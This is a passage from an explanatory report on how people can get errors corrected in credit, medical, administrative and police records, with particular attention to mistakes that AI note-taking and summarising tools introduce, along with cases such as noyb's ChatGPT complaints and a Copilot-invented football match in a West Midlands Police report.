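In May 2025 the judge decided that the CFPB didn't have to prove an individual error, because it was enforcing the law for the public. But she dismissed two claims that Experian's coding of disputes and its reliance on furnishers were unfair practices, because the agency had alleged only possible harm, not that either practice led to a wrong result. Similar claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act went ahead. Experian has a point, because a careless investigation can still reach the right answer.

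The CFPB then rewrote its complaint twice. In October 2025 the judge rejected Experian's last attempt to have claims dismissed as too late, and in January 2026 she struck out some of its defences. When the case history in the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc.* was last updated, the two sides were still exchanging evidence. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. At this stage, a judge has to assume that they are and ask whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

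### What carries over to AI-written public records

A council could handle a dispute much as a bank does when it checks a wrong balance against its own database. If the council passes the mother's denial to the social worker, who rereads the approved note and confirms it, nobody has learned anything, because the note is what the mother was disputing.

Like the Ohio man's, her objection could also lose its meaning as it is passed on. If a clerk or a summarising tool files it under "disagrees with assessment", the manager will expect an argument about the social worker's judgement and may never learn that her objection was that the software had dropped the word "never". Councils can easily avoid this by passing on the person's own words.

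People who dispute administrative records probably give up about as often as people who dispute credit reports, and perhaps more often. In the FTC's study, half of the participants who still believed they were right planned to stop disputing, even though they had received expert help. A parent under investigation may also worry that a second complaint will make her look uncooperative.

Some errors are in the software, and disputing individual entries is a poor way to find them. In 2022 a coding error at Equifax produced wrong credit scores for about three weeks. A $100 million settlement would cover around 4 million people (Manins, 2026, *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*), but it was still a proposal in October 2026, and Equifax denies wrongdoing (KIRO 7, 2026, *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over credit score errors*). A person who checked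 their credit report during those weeks might have found every entry correct and still had the wrong score. Similarly, if a note-taking tool tends to leave out mental-health details, a hundred patients could each get one note corrected without anyone fixing the tool.

Public bodies should also expect more objections written with AI's help. Many will come from people with a real error to report who find official letters difficult. A council that filters by wording, as the bureaus reportedly do, would reject some of these people's objections. It would do better to ask whether the letter identifies an entry that somebody can check.

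The success rate is much less likely to apply to councils. In the FTC's study, 206 of 262 people got at least one change, but lenders usually have account records that can settle a question about a balance. A council may have nothing as reliable if it has deleted its recording. If it still has the recording, it has better evidence than most lenders and far fewer disputes to handle than TransUnion.

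The law also treats unverifiable entries differently. A US credit bureau must delete an entry that it can't verify, which helps people whose furnishers don't reply or have lost their records. If the entry was correct, the worst result is usually that a lender doesn't learn about an unpaid debt. A council that can't verify a remark about suicide will be much more reluctant to delete it, because a child could be in danger if the mother did say it.

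## Asking a public body or hospital to correct its record

A public body that doubts an entry can delete it, rewrite it, add to it, attach a note or leave it alone. The deadline for its decision and who can overrule it depend on whether the request falls under the GDPR, the US Privacy Act or the US HIPAA rules.

### Three procedures

| | GDPR and UK GDPR | Privacy Act of 1974 | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
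| Who may ask | Anyone the data is about | US citizens and permanent residents | The patient or a representative |
| Who decides | The record-keeper | The federal agency | The hospital, doctor or insurer |
| First deadline | One month to act or refuse | 10 working days to acknowledge, then a "prompt" decision | 60 days to act or refuse |
| Extension | Two more months | No fixed limit to extend | 30 more days, once |
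| Appeal | The data protection authority; in the UK, usually the record-keeper first | The head of the agency or a deputy, who has 30 working days and can extend this for good cause | A complaint to the provider or the US health department |
| Court | Yes | Yes, and the judge decides afresh | No right to sue under HIPAA |

In England, a patient can tell a member of staff what is wrong, according to NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records*. An email is safer because it proves the date. Under Article 12A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which took effect in February 2026, the one-month limit for responding starts when the organisation receives the request. If the organisation reasonably doubts who is asking, the month starts only when it receives proof of identity, so sending proof with the request saves time.

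The organisation can refuse if it is satisfied that the entry is accurate, if it can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, or if national law provides an exemption. Irish law, for example, restricts the right to rectification in order to protect important public interests and freedom of expression, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The right to rectification*. An organisation that refuses must give reasons and tell the person where they can complain. Since 19 June 2026, UK organisations must also tell the person that they can complain to the organisation itself, which must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days.

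The next step in the UK is to complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), but its view is hard to overturn. Ashby, in *Rectification Of Inaccuracies Within Medical Records*, a commentary on the 2025 case *Bellamy v Information Commissioner*, explains that the usual tribunal application can only make the ICO respond to a complaint or report on its progress. Someone who thinks the ICO reached the wrong answer has to seek judicial review. They can also take the record-keeper to court directly.

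In European law, *Article 18 Right to restriction of processing* also lets a person who contests an entry ask the organisation to stop using it until it has been checked. The organisation may still store the entry, and may use it with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect somebody else or for an important public interest. A hospital could therefore leave a disputed diagnosis out of an insurance report during the check, but a child protection service would probably argue that it needs a disputed remark about suicide to protect the child. Neither of the American laws provides a similar right.

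The **Privacy Act** lets a person ask a federal agency to correct anything in their record that is not accurate, relevant, timely or complete. It covers only records that the agency looks up by a person's name or number, so a transcript in an ordinary folder of meeting files might fall outside it. Many law enforcement files are exempt, and the law doesn't cover city police or a state's child protection agency.

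If the head of the agency upholds a refusal to correct a record, the person can file a short statement of disagreement, which the agency must include whenever it later discloses the disputed entry. The person can also sue, and the judge can order the correction. Courts generally won't let people use this procedure to reargue the decision that a record describes. A veteran could use it to correct the date of an injury, for instance, but not to overturn a denial of benefits.

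Under HIPAA, a provider can require the request to be in writing and to give a reason. It then has 60 days to act, according to *Requests for Amending Medical Records*, guidance from the malpractice insurer MICA. The provider can refuse if the entry is accurate and complete, if the entry isn't part of the records it uses to make decisions about the patient, or if the patient has no right to see it.

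A provider can also refuse if it did not create the entry, unless the patient has reason to believe that its creator can no longer act on the request. This matters for AI errors because they spread. If a clinic's AI tool records an allergy the patient doesn't have and a hospital imports the clinic's note, the hospital can refuse to correct it and tell the patient to ask the clinic.

Under *45 CFR § 164.526* (2020), a provider that refuses to correct a record must do so in plain language and tell the patient how to file a statement of disagreement. A patient who doesn't file one can ask the provider to send the original request and the refusal with any future disclosure of the disputed entry.

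All three procedures tend to lead back to the person who approved the entry. American health staff interviewed for *Provider and information technology operations staff perspectives* agreed that a provider must approve any change to medical data. NHS England tells records staff to consult the professional who made the entry and ask whether the evidence at the time justified it. That is sensible for a judgement about symptoms, but if AI wrote the note, someone should also listen to the recording.

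### Which outcome suits which error

An organisation should replace the text if it can establish what the entry ought to have said, so that a reader in a hurry sees only the correct version. It can usually establish this when the error is a substitution, such as a wrong drug or a remark credited to the wrong speaker.

If an AI scribe left out a patient's account of panic attacks, the hospital can correct the omission by adding the account to the record. Article 16 also expressly allows people to complete a record with a supplementary statement. The addition should show when it was made and who supplied it, because a doctor may give more weight to something the patient said during the appointment than to something the patient wrote six months later.

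Annotation means leaving the entry in place with a warning. It suits an error that somebody has already acted on, or an entry that nobody can now check. If the organisation knows the entry is wrong, NHS England advises adding a note that it is inaccurate and that staff should no longer take it into account. This is much more useful to the next reader than a note saying only that the patient disputes the entry.

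Refusing a correction but adding the person's statement of disagreement to the record is appropriate when a professional holds the disputed opinion. One American doctor wrote that a patient's social life was "absolutely chaotic", and the patient wanted the phrase removed. The doctor refused but was happy for the file to include the patient's view. The same approach is a poor response to someone who believes that software invented an entry, because it treats a question of fact as a difference of opinion.

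The value of a statement also depends on whether anyone has to read it. The ICO calls a note of the person's challenge good practice, while NHS England calls it a right. In Sweden's Uppsala region, patients could attach comments to their medical notes. A small symbol showed staff that there was a comment, but they had no legal duty to read it. According to *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, some patients greeted their doctor by name in these comments, evidently expecting the doctor to read them. The function disappeared at the end of 2021 when its technology became obsolete.

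### Correcting a record while preserving it

A wrong diagnosis may have to stay on file because it explains the treatment. If a hospital deletes it, the doctor loses a defence, and a patient harmed by the treatment loses evidence of what went wrong.

NHS England tells staff never to delete the original entry. In paper records, they should cross it out with a single line so that it remains readable, initial it and write the correct information. Electronic systems keep an audit trail of changes, and staff should explain why they changed an entry. HIPAA similarly requires a provider that accepts an amendment to at least append it to the affected record or link to it, according to the text reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*.

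An appended correction preserves everything but can be easy to miss. If the wrong diagnosis is on page one and the correction is on page nine, a doctor with five minutes may read only page one. An AI tool that summarises the file could also leave out the correction. It is better to put the correct diagnosis where the wrong one was, with the date and reason for the change, and keep the old version in the record's history so that an investigator can still find out what the last doctor saw.

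Patients may reasonably object that the old version is still on file. Someone whom an AI tool falsely described as a drug user won't want every receptionist to be able to open it. Hospitals can restrict old versions to staff who investigate complaints or review past care. Asking for a correction can also add to the file. The form in University of Michigan Health-West's *Medical Record Patient Amendment* (2024) warns patients that their request will become part of their medical record even if the provider refuses it.

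Hospitals can also misapply the principle of preservation to AI errors. NHS England says a working diagnosis that doctors later rule out is not an inaccuracy, so staff shouldn't amend it. Hall Render's *Health care privacy law takeaways for a compliant 2026* (2026), guidance from an American law firm, similarly says that an amendment must reflect the provider's clinical judgement at the time, not what they learned later. Both rules assume that the doctor made the judgement. If an AI tool wrote down a diagnosis the doctor had never considered, the rules support the patient's request to remove it from the current note, because the note would then show more accurately what the doctor thought that day.

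### How often requests succeed

*Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests* (Hanauer, Preib and colleagues, 2014) gives the most detailed figures. It covers 205 forms that 181 patients submitted to the University of Michigan's hospitals and clinics between March 2006 and December 2012. The forms contained 818 separate amendment requests. Clinicians approved 406 (49.6%) and denied 391 (47.8%), and the outcome of the other 21 was unclear or didn't fit either category.

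| What the patient wanted | Requests | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct wrong information | 636 | 49.7% |
| Add missing information | 128 | 58.6% |
| Remove true information | 54 | 27.8% |

Some of the approved corrections were for errors that closely resemble those AI makes. One note recorded "fibrocystic breast cancer" for a woman who had fibrocystic breast disease, which is benign. Another recorded "two grown children" for a woman with two teenagers.

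The reasons for refusal are more worrying. Clinicians mostly ticked a standard reason on a form, but 51 responses included an explanation. In 22, the clinician insisted that the information was correct without giving details. In seven, the clinician said that it came from earlier records. One wrote, "The sentence is copied in its entirety from the admission MD note". In two more, the clinician who saw the patient had left, and in another the clinician couldn't remember the case. None of these last ten explanations shows that the entry was true. Summarising tools will probably lead more clinicians to cite earlier records, since the tools copy old errors into new documents.

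The approval rate is for requests, not patients, so a few people who made many requests could have shifted it considerably. It also doesn't measure how many of the denied requests were justified. Some approvals had little to do with accuracy. One clinician refused a change but eventually agreed to it to stop the patient's emails.

Requests based on the patient portal or a printed visit summary were approved much more often, in 35 of 36 cases. The researchers took this to suggest that easier access could lead to more corrections. That may be true, but the portal showed items such as medications and allergies rather than doctors' full notes, and a list is easier to correct than a paragraph about someone's behaviour. An AI error in a medication list should therefore be much easier to fix than one in a psychiatric assessment.

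Very few patients made a formal request. The 205 forms amounted to about 0.2% of the number of requests for copies of records over the same period. In the larger survey by Bell and colleagues, about one in five patients who read their notes found a mistake. The two figures come from different groups of patients, and the Michigan archive left out informal requests and some early forms, but these differences can hardly explain such a large gap. Patients in Michigan also had to contact the records department to get the form.

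*Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record* (Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 12,334 patients who used Sweden's national portal, of whom 6,277 had found an error or omission. Of those 6,277, about 42% did nothing, 24% told a professional at their next visit, and 19% phoned the clinic. Patients could not request a correction through the portal. Those who had received mental health care reported more errors than others (51% against 36%), and more of them considered the worst error very important, but they were no more likely to act. The researchers suggest that some patients feared seeming bothersome. Patients who do complain may hear nothing. One respondent in *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* asked a therapist to remove the description "disinterested and absent" and never got a reply.

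More people suggest corrections when asked. In a pilot at Geisinger, an American health system, patients received their medication list before an appointment and could comment on it. For The Record, a trade magazine, reports that patients requested changes on 89% of the forms they returned, and that pharmacists accepted 67% of those changes after phoning the patients. In a study by the patient-access group OpenNotes, 85% of patients who reported an error were satisfied with how the provider resolved it, according to TechTarget. Some of them may have been satisfied with an explanation, so the 85% doesn't measure how often providers corrected the record.

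The European Union plans to make correction requests easier. *A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access* quotes the proposal for a European Health Data Space, under which people could "easily request rectification online". The final regulation, adopted in 2025, keeps this right, but it won't apply until 2029 at the earliest.

Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that the Irish authority is receiving many more complaints because people use AI to compile them, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many records are wrong. The commissioners have asked for something "short and to the point". A person whose record contains a wrong diagnosis should keep their complaint short, since a regulator can check one quoted sentence much faster than ten pages about the GDPR.

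### When the organisation says it can't correct the data

Organisations sometimes say their software prevents them from correcting a record. In 2019 the Brussels Court of Appeal decided that a bank had to spell a customer's name with its accent, although the bank argued that its old computer system couldn't store one. The Irish Data Protection Commission was more sympathetic to a healthcare group that couldn't record the accent in an Irish patient's name, partly because the group identified patients by number. Both disputes were about a single character, and a hospital would find it much harder to justify leaving a false diagnosis uncorrected this way.

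OpenAI has used a similar argument about ChatGPT. On 29 April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a person noyb represented. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority tried conciliation and later decided that the case was not its responsibility alone. In January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending in late October 2026.

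The second complaint is about a much more harmful error. ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The story was false but included details that resembled his real life. noyb (2025) filed the complaint in Norway on 20 March 2025, accusing OpenAI of violating the GDPR's principle of accuracy and asking the authority to order it to delete the output and adjust the model. Ireland has since taken over this case too, and noyb listed it as pending in late November 2026. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, but noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's web search, so the model may not have changed.

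Lawyers also disagree about whether every false statement by a chatbot is personal data. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, argues that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. An AI-written clinic note should easily count as personal data under this test, because its readers take it as fact.

Neither complaint is about an administrative record, and a hospital shouldn't be able to use OpenAI's argument. OpenAI would have to change how a model responds to countless possible questions, while a hospital only has to correct the diagnosis in the note, even if the tool that wrote it would make the same mistake again.

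### A wrong diagnosis, from request to appeal

Suppose a woman in England sees a hospital doctor about poor sleep on 7 September 2026 and mentions that her sister has bipolar disorder. The hospital's AI tool lists bipolar disorder as the woman's own diagnosis, and the doctor approves the note. She reads it on 14 September and emails the hospital that day, with proof of identity:

> The note of my appointment on 7 September gives my diagnosis as bipolar disorder. Nobody has diagnosed me with this. I mentioned that a relative has it. Please correct the note and any diagnosis code based on it, and do not use the entry while you check. Please also keep the recording and the AI draft, and send me copies before you change anything.

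The last sentence addresses NHS England's warning to staff that amending a record after someone has requested a full copy would be a crime. The offence covers changes meant to prevent disclosure, so a hospital that saves and sends the original first should be free to correct the note.

The hospital has until 14 October to respond. On 9 October it refuses, because the doctor has reread the note and believes it reflects a clinical opinion. The hospital offers to attach the patient's comments. If she hadn't asked the hospital to keep the recording, a tool that deletes audio after 30 days would have erased it on 7 October.

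On 12 October she complains to the hospital. She asks which symptoms the diagnosis was based on, and why the doctor offered no treatment for it and didn't refer her to a psychiatrist. She also asks for someone other than the doctor to listen to the recording. The hospital must acknowledge her complaint within 30 days, but has no fixed deadline for resolving it.

A records manager plays the recording and hears the remark about her sister. On 16 November the hospital changes the note:

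> Diagnosis: insomnia. This entry was corrected on 16 November 2026. The original note listed bipolar disorder because an AI tool misinterpreted a remark about a relative. The doctor had not diagnosed bipolar disorder. The original version is in the record history.

If the hospital had refused again, she could have complained to the ICO or asked a court to order the correction.

A private hospital in the United States would have to answer the same request, made on 14 September, by 13 November, or by 13 December if it extended the deadline. If it refused, she could file a statement of disagreement and complain to the health department, but she couldn't sue under HIPAA. At a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, she could also use the Privacy Act. The department would have to acknowledge her request by 28 September, and if its internal review went against her, she could ask a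 federal judge to order the correction.

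## Correcting records the person is not allowed to read

Unlike the woman with the wrong diagnosis, a man on a terrorist watchlist can't quote the line he objects to, because the government won't tell him whether he is on the list. People in police intelligence files, some immigration files and lists of suspected fraudsters are in much the same position. Somebody else has to check these records for them, usually without the facts they could supply.

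### Why agencies keep records secret

Agencies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a review by the US Congress's auditors, explains that people who learn they are on the list could change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. They might also work out how the government identified them. If police show a suspect an entry about his meeting with three other people, he knows that one of them may have talked.

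The US government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that somebody is on the watchlist. This frustrates people who aren't on it, but if the government reassured all of them, anyone it didn't reassure could infer that they were on it.

Fraud investigators have a similar problem, since explaining what makes a tax return look suspicious helps fraudsters avoid detection. The UK Home Office can withhold personal data if disclosure would be likely to harm immigration control, for instance by warning somebody of an enforcement visit. Courts found earlier versions of this exemption unlawful in 2021 and 2023 because they lacked safeguards, and the Home Office must now decide case by case.

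These arguments justify hiding particular facts while disclosure would do harm. They are much weaker for an old entry about a closed investigation. They also don't justify leaving an error uncorrected, because police gain nothing by watching the wrong man.

### Indirect access, step by step

The GDPR doesn't cover police work on crime in the European Union. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, does, and each member state implements it through its own legislation. Indirect access under the directive normally works like this:

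1. The person asks the police for their data. The police can refuse if national law allows it and the refusal is necessary and proportionate, for example to protect an investigation or an informant.
2. The police give written reasons, unless the reasons would themselves reveal the secret. They must still document the reasons and make them available to the supervisory authority.
3. The person asks the supervisory authority to act for them. It can demand all the data from the police, and any other information it needs.
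4. The authority checks whether the police are handling the data lawfully, and can order them to correct or erase it. If the person disputes an entry and nobody can establish whether it is accurate, the police must restrict its use instead of erasing it.
5. The authority tells the person, at a minimum, that it has made all the necessary checks and that they can go to court.

The last step can leave the person knowing almost nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2023) describes a Belgian applicant, known as BA, who worked part-time for a charity. In 2016 he needed security clearance to help put up and take down the installations for a development event in Brussels. The National Security Authority refused it because the data it had received showed he had taken part in ten demonstrations since 2007.

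In February 2020 BA's lawyer asked for access to the data. As Gobert emphasises in a commentary on the case, Belgian law requires the indirect route for police records, so the request went to the body that supervises police information. In June that body replied that it had carried out the checks and added: "If necessary, the personal data have been amended or erased."

BA couldn't tell from this whether the police still recorded him as attending ten demonstrations, nine, or none. If he had attended only eight, he couldn't point out which two were wrong.

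### The 2023 ruling on judicial review

BA and the Ligue des droits humains, a human rights group, sued the supervisory body. A Brussels court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. The appeal court then asked the Court of Justice whether BA was entitled to a legal remedy against the supervisory body, and whether EU law could validly permit such an uninformative answer.

In November 2023 the judges held that he was entitled to a remedy. When an authority closes a check, it makes a binding decision about the person, who must be able to challenge it in court. The court must review whether the authority did its checks properly and whether it should have ordered a correction.

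The judges upheld the minimum answer, but the authority cannot give it to everyone as a standard reply. National law must balance the need for secrecy against the person's rights. As far as possible, it must also let the authority decide, after a confidential discussion with the police, whether it can briefly tell the person what it found and changed. If the person gets only the minimum, the court must be able to examine all the authority's grounds and evidence, including the reasons the police documented for refusing access.

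The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-333/22* (2023) addresses the Belgian system more directly than the court's ruling does, and treats a blanket exemption from direct access as incompatible with EU law. The appeal court hadn't put that question to the judges, and their ruling doesn't settle it.

People like BA can now have a judge read the file, but they still can't read it themselves, so they have to decide whether to sue without knowing whether anything in it is wrong. The judge may only be able to check police documents against other police documents. If software had matched BA's face to a photograph of another man at a march, every later document could also record that BA was there.

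### How often a secret check changes the record

Figures on indirect access are scarce. The best-known ones come from France and predate the directive. In 2009 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, reported on its checks of STIC, a national police file of recorded offences. Only 17% of the entries on suspects that it checked in 2008 for people using indirect access were accurate. The police amended 66%, some of them only slightly, and deleted the other 17%. One common problem was that prosecutors hadn't told the police when they dropped a case.

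The STIC entries that people asked to have checked may have contained more errors than the rest, because those people may have had more reason to suspect a mistake. The CNIL could also compare an entry with what the prosecutors had decided, but a suspicion that never led to a case has no such decision to compare it with.

The American watchlist records suspicions about people. Travellers who have been searched repeatedly or couldn't board a flight can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). If their details match or nearly match a watchlist entry, the case goes to the centre that maintains the list. Its staff decide whether the traveller is the person in the entry, and whether that person should stay on the list.

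US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. Most had nothing to do with the watchlist. The traveller might have been picked at random for a search, for example. GAO found that 289 did involve it:

| Outcome | Inquiries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to watchlist status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
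| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 | 3% |

Excluding the 21 cases of mistaken identity, 268 inquiries came from people who were on the list, and 97 of these (36%) led to removal or a lower level. This isn't an error rate, because someone may have belonged on the list in 2019 and come off it after cutting ties with a suspect. The 171 unchanged cases may also include mistakes that the reviewers had no way to see.

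Most applicants don't learn which row of the table they are in. The letter they receive may say that the programme has made any necessary changes, much like the Belgian reply to BA. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, criticises the process for not giving travellers information they can act on.

An exception applies to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents whom an airline has turned away because they are on the No Fly List. They can ask the programme to confirm that they are on the list and, where possible, to give reasons, and can then send evidence in reply. Nine people did so in the same period. By its end, one had moved to a lower level and eight were still waiting.

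A lawsuit may work better. When the watchlist centre learns that someone with a watchlist-related inquiry has also sued, it gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any updates that could affect the person's status. Some people may come off the list as a result, possibly without learning what was wrong.

### Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

In November 2004, an FBI agent named Kelley accidentally put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the no-fly list while filling in a watchlist form. According to a Just Security article by an expert who testified for her, the form asked agents to tick the lists that a person should *not* be on, and Kelley did the opposite. The error did not involve generative AI. Ibrahim found out about it after eight years in court.

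In January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials then took her off the no-fly list, and she flew the next day.

The mistaken no-fly entry had therefore lasted about two months, but Ibrahim still lost her visa. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014) quotes an internal email from a State Department official who had a stack of visas to revoke, including hers. The files contained "virtually no derogatory information", and the official didn't have time to contact the agent on each case to learn why the FBI was interested in these people. The department decided that the existence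 of an investigation was reason enough, and revoked Ibrahim's visa at the end of the month.

She asked for redress in March 2005, through the programme that preceded DHS TRIP. A year later the Transportation Security Administration replied that it had modified any of her records that needed correcting, but did not tell her whether any did. In 2009 a consular officer refused her a new visa and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form. The judge found it reasonable for her to suspect that Kelley's mistake had caused the visa refusals, but did not find that it had.

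Ibrahim had sued in January 2006. The district court twice dismissed claims against the federal government, and an appeals court twice revived part of the case. The Intercept (2014) reports that in 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder invoked the state secrets privilege, declaring under penalty of perjury that disclosure could significantly harm national security. The judge read the disputed documents in private and upheld the privilege for nearly all the classified ones. Government lawyers had assured the court that neither side could use evidence withheld in this way. As the trial approached, they argued instead that the judge had to dismiss the case because its core was secret, but he refused.

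Kelley first learned of his mistake when he gave sworn testimony before the trial, eight years after filling in the form. The government then conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat and never had been. In January 2014 the judge ordered the agencies to remove or correct the mistaken designations in all their databases and to swear that they had done so. He pointed out that revealing the error "could not and has not betrayed any worthwhile methods or sources".

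Ibrahim knew she wasn't a terrorist, but she couldn't have explained the error even if she had seen the entry, because only Kelley knew which lists he had meant to put her on. A phone call to him in 2005 could have settled it. But the watchlist centre's redress staff work mainly from existing records and don't have to contact the agency that made the entry. In this case the database matched the form, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

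### The Dutch fraud list

From 2013 until February 2020, staff at the Dutch tax authority recorded signs of possible fraud in a database called the Fraud Signalling Facility (FSV). It held entries on about 270,000 people, some of them children. The tax authority didn't tell them, and hardly anyone outside the agency knew the database existed, so they couldn't dispute their entries. Employees had made the entries, so this list didn't begin with generative AI either.

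Being on the list could have serious effects. The Dutch data protection authority found that some people wrongly listed as fraudsters couldn't get a payment plan for their tax debts.

The tax authority shut the database down after journalists reported on it, and began writing to the people listed in it in 2021. In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million, partly for inaccurate and outdated entries. The regulator also found that the tax authority had no legal basis for the database, had kept data too long and had protected it poorly.

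Anyone who managed to read their own entry could have told the tax authority that they weren't a fraudster, but they couldn't have discovered that the whole database was unlawful or that its staff were failing to keep other people's entries up to date. A regulator with access to the system can find these problems without knowing anything about the individuals. However, the regulator in this case acted only after the list had been in use for years.

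### The football match that never happened

Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, generated a false statement that ended up in an English police report. The statement was about a football club's supporters rather than an identifiable person, so it wasn't an error in an administrative record as such. But the case shows how an invented fact can get into police material and who is likely to notice.

On 16 October 2025, after advice from West Midlands Police, a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The force then wrote a report for another meeting on 24 October. The report gave Maccabi's most recent match in the UK as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

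There was no such match. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told a parliamentary committee on 1 December that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the date of the supposed match, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2025). He had expected officers preparing a proper intelligence report to talk to London's police about how Maccabi's fans had behaved, and any officer who tried to do so would have discovered the mistake.

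Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, admitted that the match was fictitious but denied that it came from AI. He first blamed "social media scraping" and later a Google search. The real source came out during an official inspection. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that Guildford repeated his denial to the inspectors, but another interviewee told them that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee on 12 January 2026. The Home Affairs Committee (2026), in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, accepts that nobody had told him about the use of Copilot, which appears to have been unauthorised, but criticises him for not finding out.

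The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the report that contained it came eight days later. But the advisory group planned to use that report to reconsider the ban. The committee also saw confidential evidence that Copilot had supplied some of the force's main claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. A police letter sent before the ban contained some of this AI-derived material.

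The force claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into a river. Dutch police told Cooke that one person had gone into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. It isn't clear whether Copilot or an officer reversed the account. The West Midlands officer who had spoken to the Dutch police copied his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of the notes, so nobody can check the email against them.

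Checks inside the force also failed. An ethics panel had questioned the force's use of AI a few weeks before the report, according to The Jewish Chronicle, but no one could tell from that whether a particular sentence was true. Some of the report's contents had also bypassed the force's intelligence staff.

The error was easier to catch because somebody leaked the report to the press and anyone can look up a football result. If Copilot had instead written that a named supporter was arrested at the match, and the claim had gone into an intelligence database, the supporter could have recognised it as false at once but would probably never have seen it.

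### Who can look on the person's behalf

Suppose an informant tells a detective that Daniel's brother was with gang members in a supermarket car park on the evening of 12 May. An AI tool summarises the conversation for the intelligence database and writes that Daniel was there, when he was actually at work.

**A regulator** can discover this error without Daniel's help by comparing the entry with the detective's recording or notes. In principle, this works for any AI-introduced error as long as the source material survives, and a random audit could catch it without a request from Daniel. But if the informant had confused the two brothers, the notes would match the database, so the regulator would find nothing wrong. A regulator that checks only whether the police may hold the entry, and for how long, might not open the notes.

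**A security-cleared advocate** is a lawyer who can read secret evidence and argue for the person. British courts use these lawyers, called special advocates, in some national security cases. They can show that an entry rests on a single informant, or press the government to disclose more. But once they have read the secret material, they generally can't discuss the case with the person without the court's permission, so Daniel's advocate couldn't ask him where he was on 12 May.

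Ibrahim's lawyers got clearance to read one category of sensitive documents, but Ibrahim didn't have it. The lawyers never applied for clearance to read the classified documents.

A judge who reads the file in private can order officials to produce more documents or answer questions, and so can reach the person who wrote the entry, as happened in Ibrahim's case. But a judge who hears only the police explanation has no reason to ask about Daniel's working hours, and most people on a secret list will never bring a case.

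**Telling the person the gist** lets them answer for themselves. In *ZZ* (2013), the Court of Justice held that an EU country that refuses someone entry on security grounds must at least tell them the essence of those grounds. The gist is more useful when it includes details. If the police tell Daniel only that they believe he associates with gang members, he can do little except deny it, but if they mention the car park and the date, he can send them his shift rota. However, if only four people were in the car park, those details could expose the informant.

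The judge in Ibrahim's case thought agents might instead interview a person about the points of concern without revealing the specifics, though he wasn't sure even this would always be safe. A detective could ask Daniel about his work in the spring and whether people ever mistake him for his brother, but would then have to recheck the entry. Kelley interviewed Ibrahim in December 2004, a month after filling in the form wrongly, and still didn't notice his mistake.

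| Who checks | What they can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | An entry that doesn't match its source, or a list with no legal basis | A false report that the police recorded accurately |
| Cleared advocate | Thin evidence and contradictions in the file | Facts that only the person could supply |
| Judge reading in private | What officials reveal under questioning | An innocent explanation that nobody in the room knows |
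| The person, from a gist | A false claim about where they were or whom they know | Errors in whatever the summary leaves out |

People can reduce this problem by giving their side before they know what the record contains. A request for indirect access doesn't have to consist of one sentence asking for a check. Daniel could write to the supervisory authority:

> I do not know whether the police hold anything about me. I have a brother who looks like me and lives at the same address, and people often confuse us. From March to July I worked evening shifts, and my employer can confirm the dates. Please compare any entry about me with the original notes or recording, and tell me as much about the result as you can.

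A gang member could write the same letter, so the authority shouldn't believe it without checking. But the letter gives the authority a reason to look at 12 May, and the authority can ask the employer for the rota.

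## Carrying a correction through to every copy

Even if the police correct an entry that wrongly puts Daniel in the car park, another force may have copied it months earlier. Records that people can read have the same problem. When the hospital replaced the false diagnosis of bipolar disorder on 16 November, the note containing it was ten weeks old, so the diagnosis could already have reached other organisations.

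### One false diagnosis in six places

Suppose the hospital wrote to the woman's GP the day after her appointment, as hospitals routinely do. The GP then referred her to a sleep clinic and, with her permission, sent a report to an insurer.

| Date | Copy | What its holder knows about the source | Who could recall or correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
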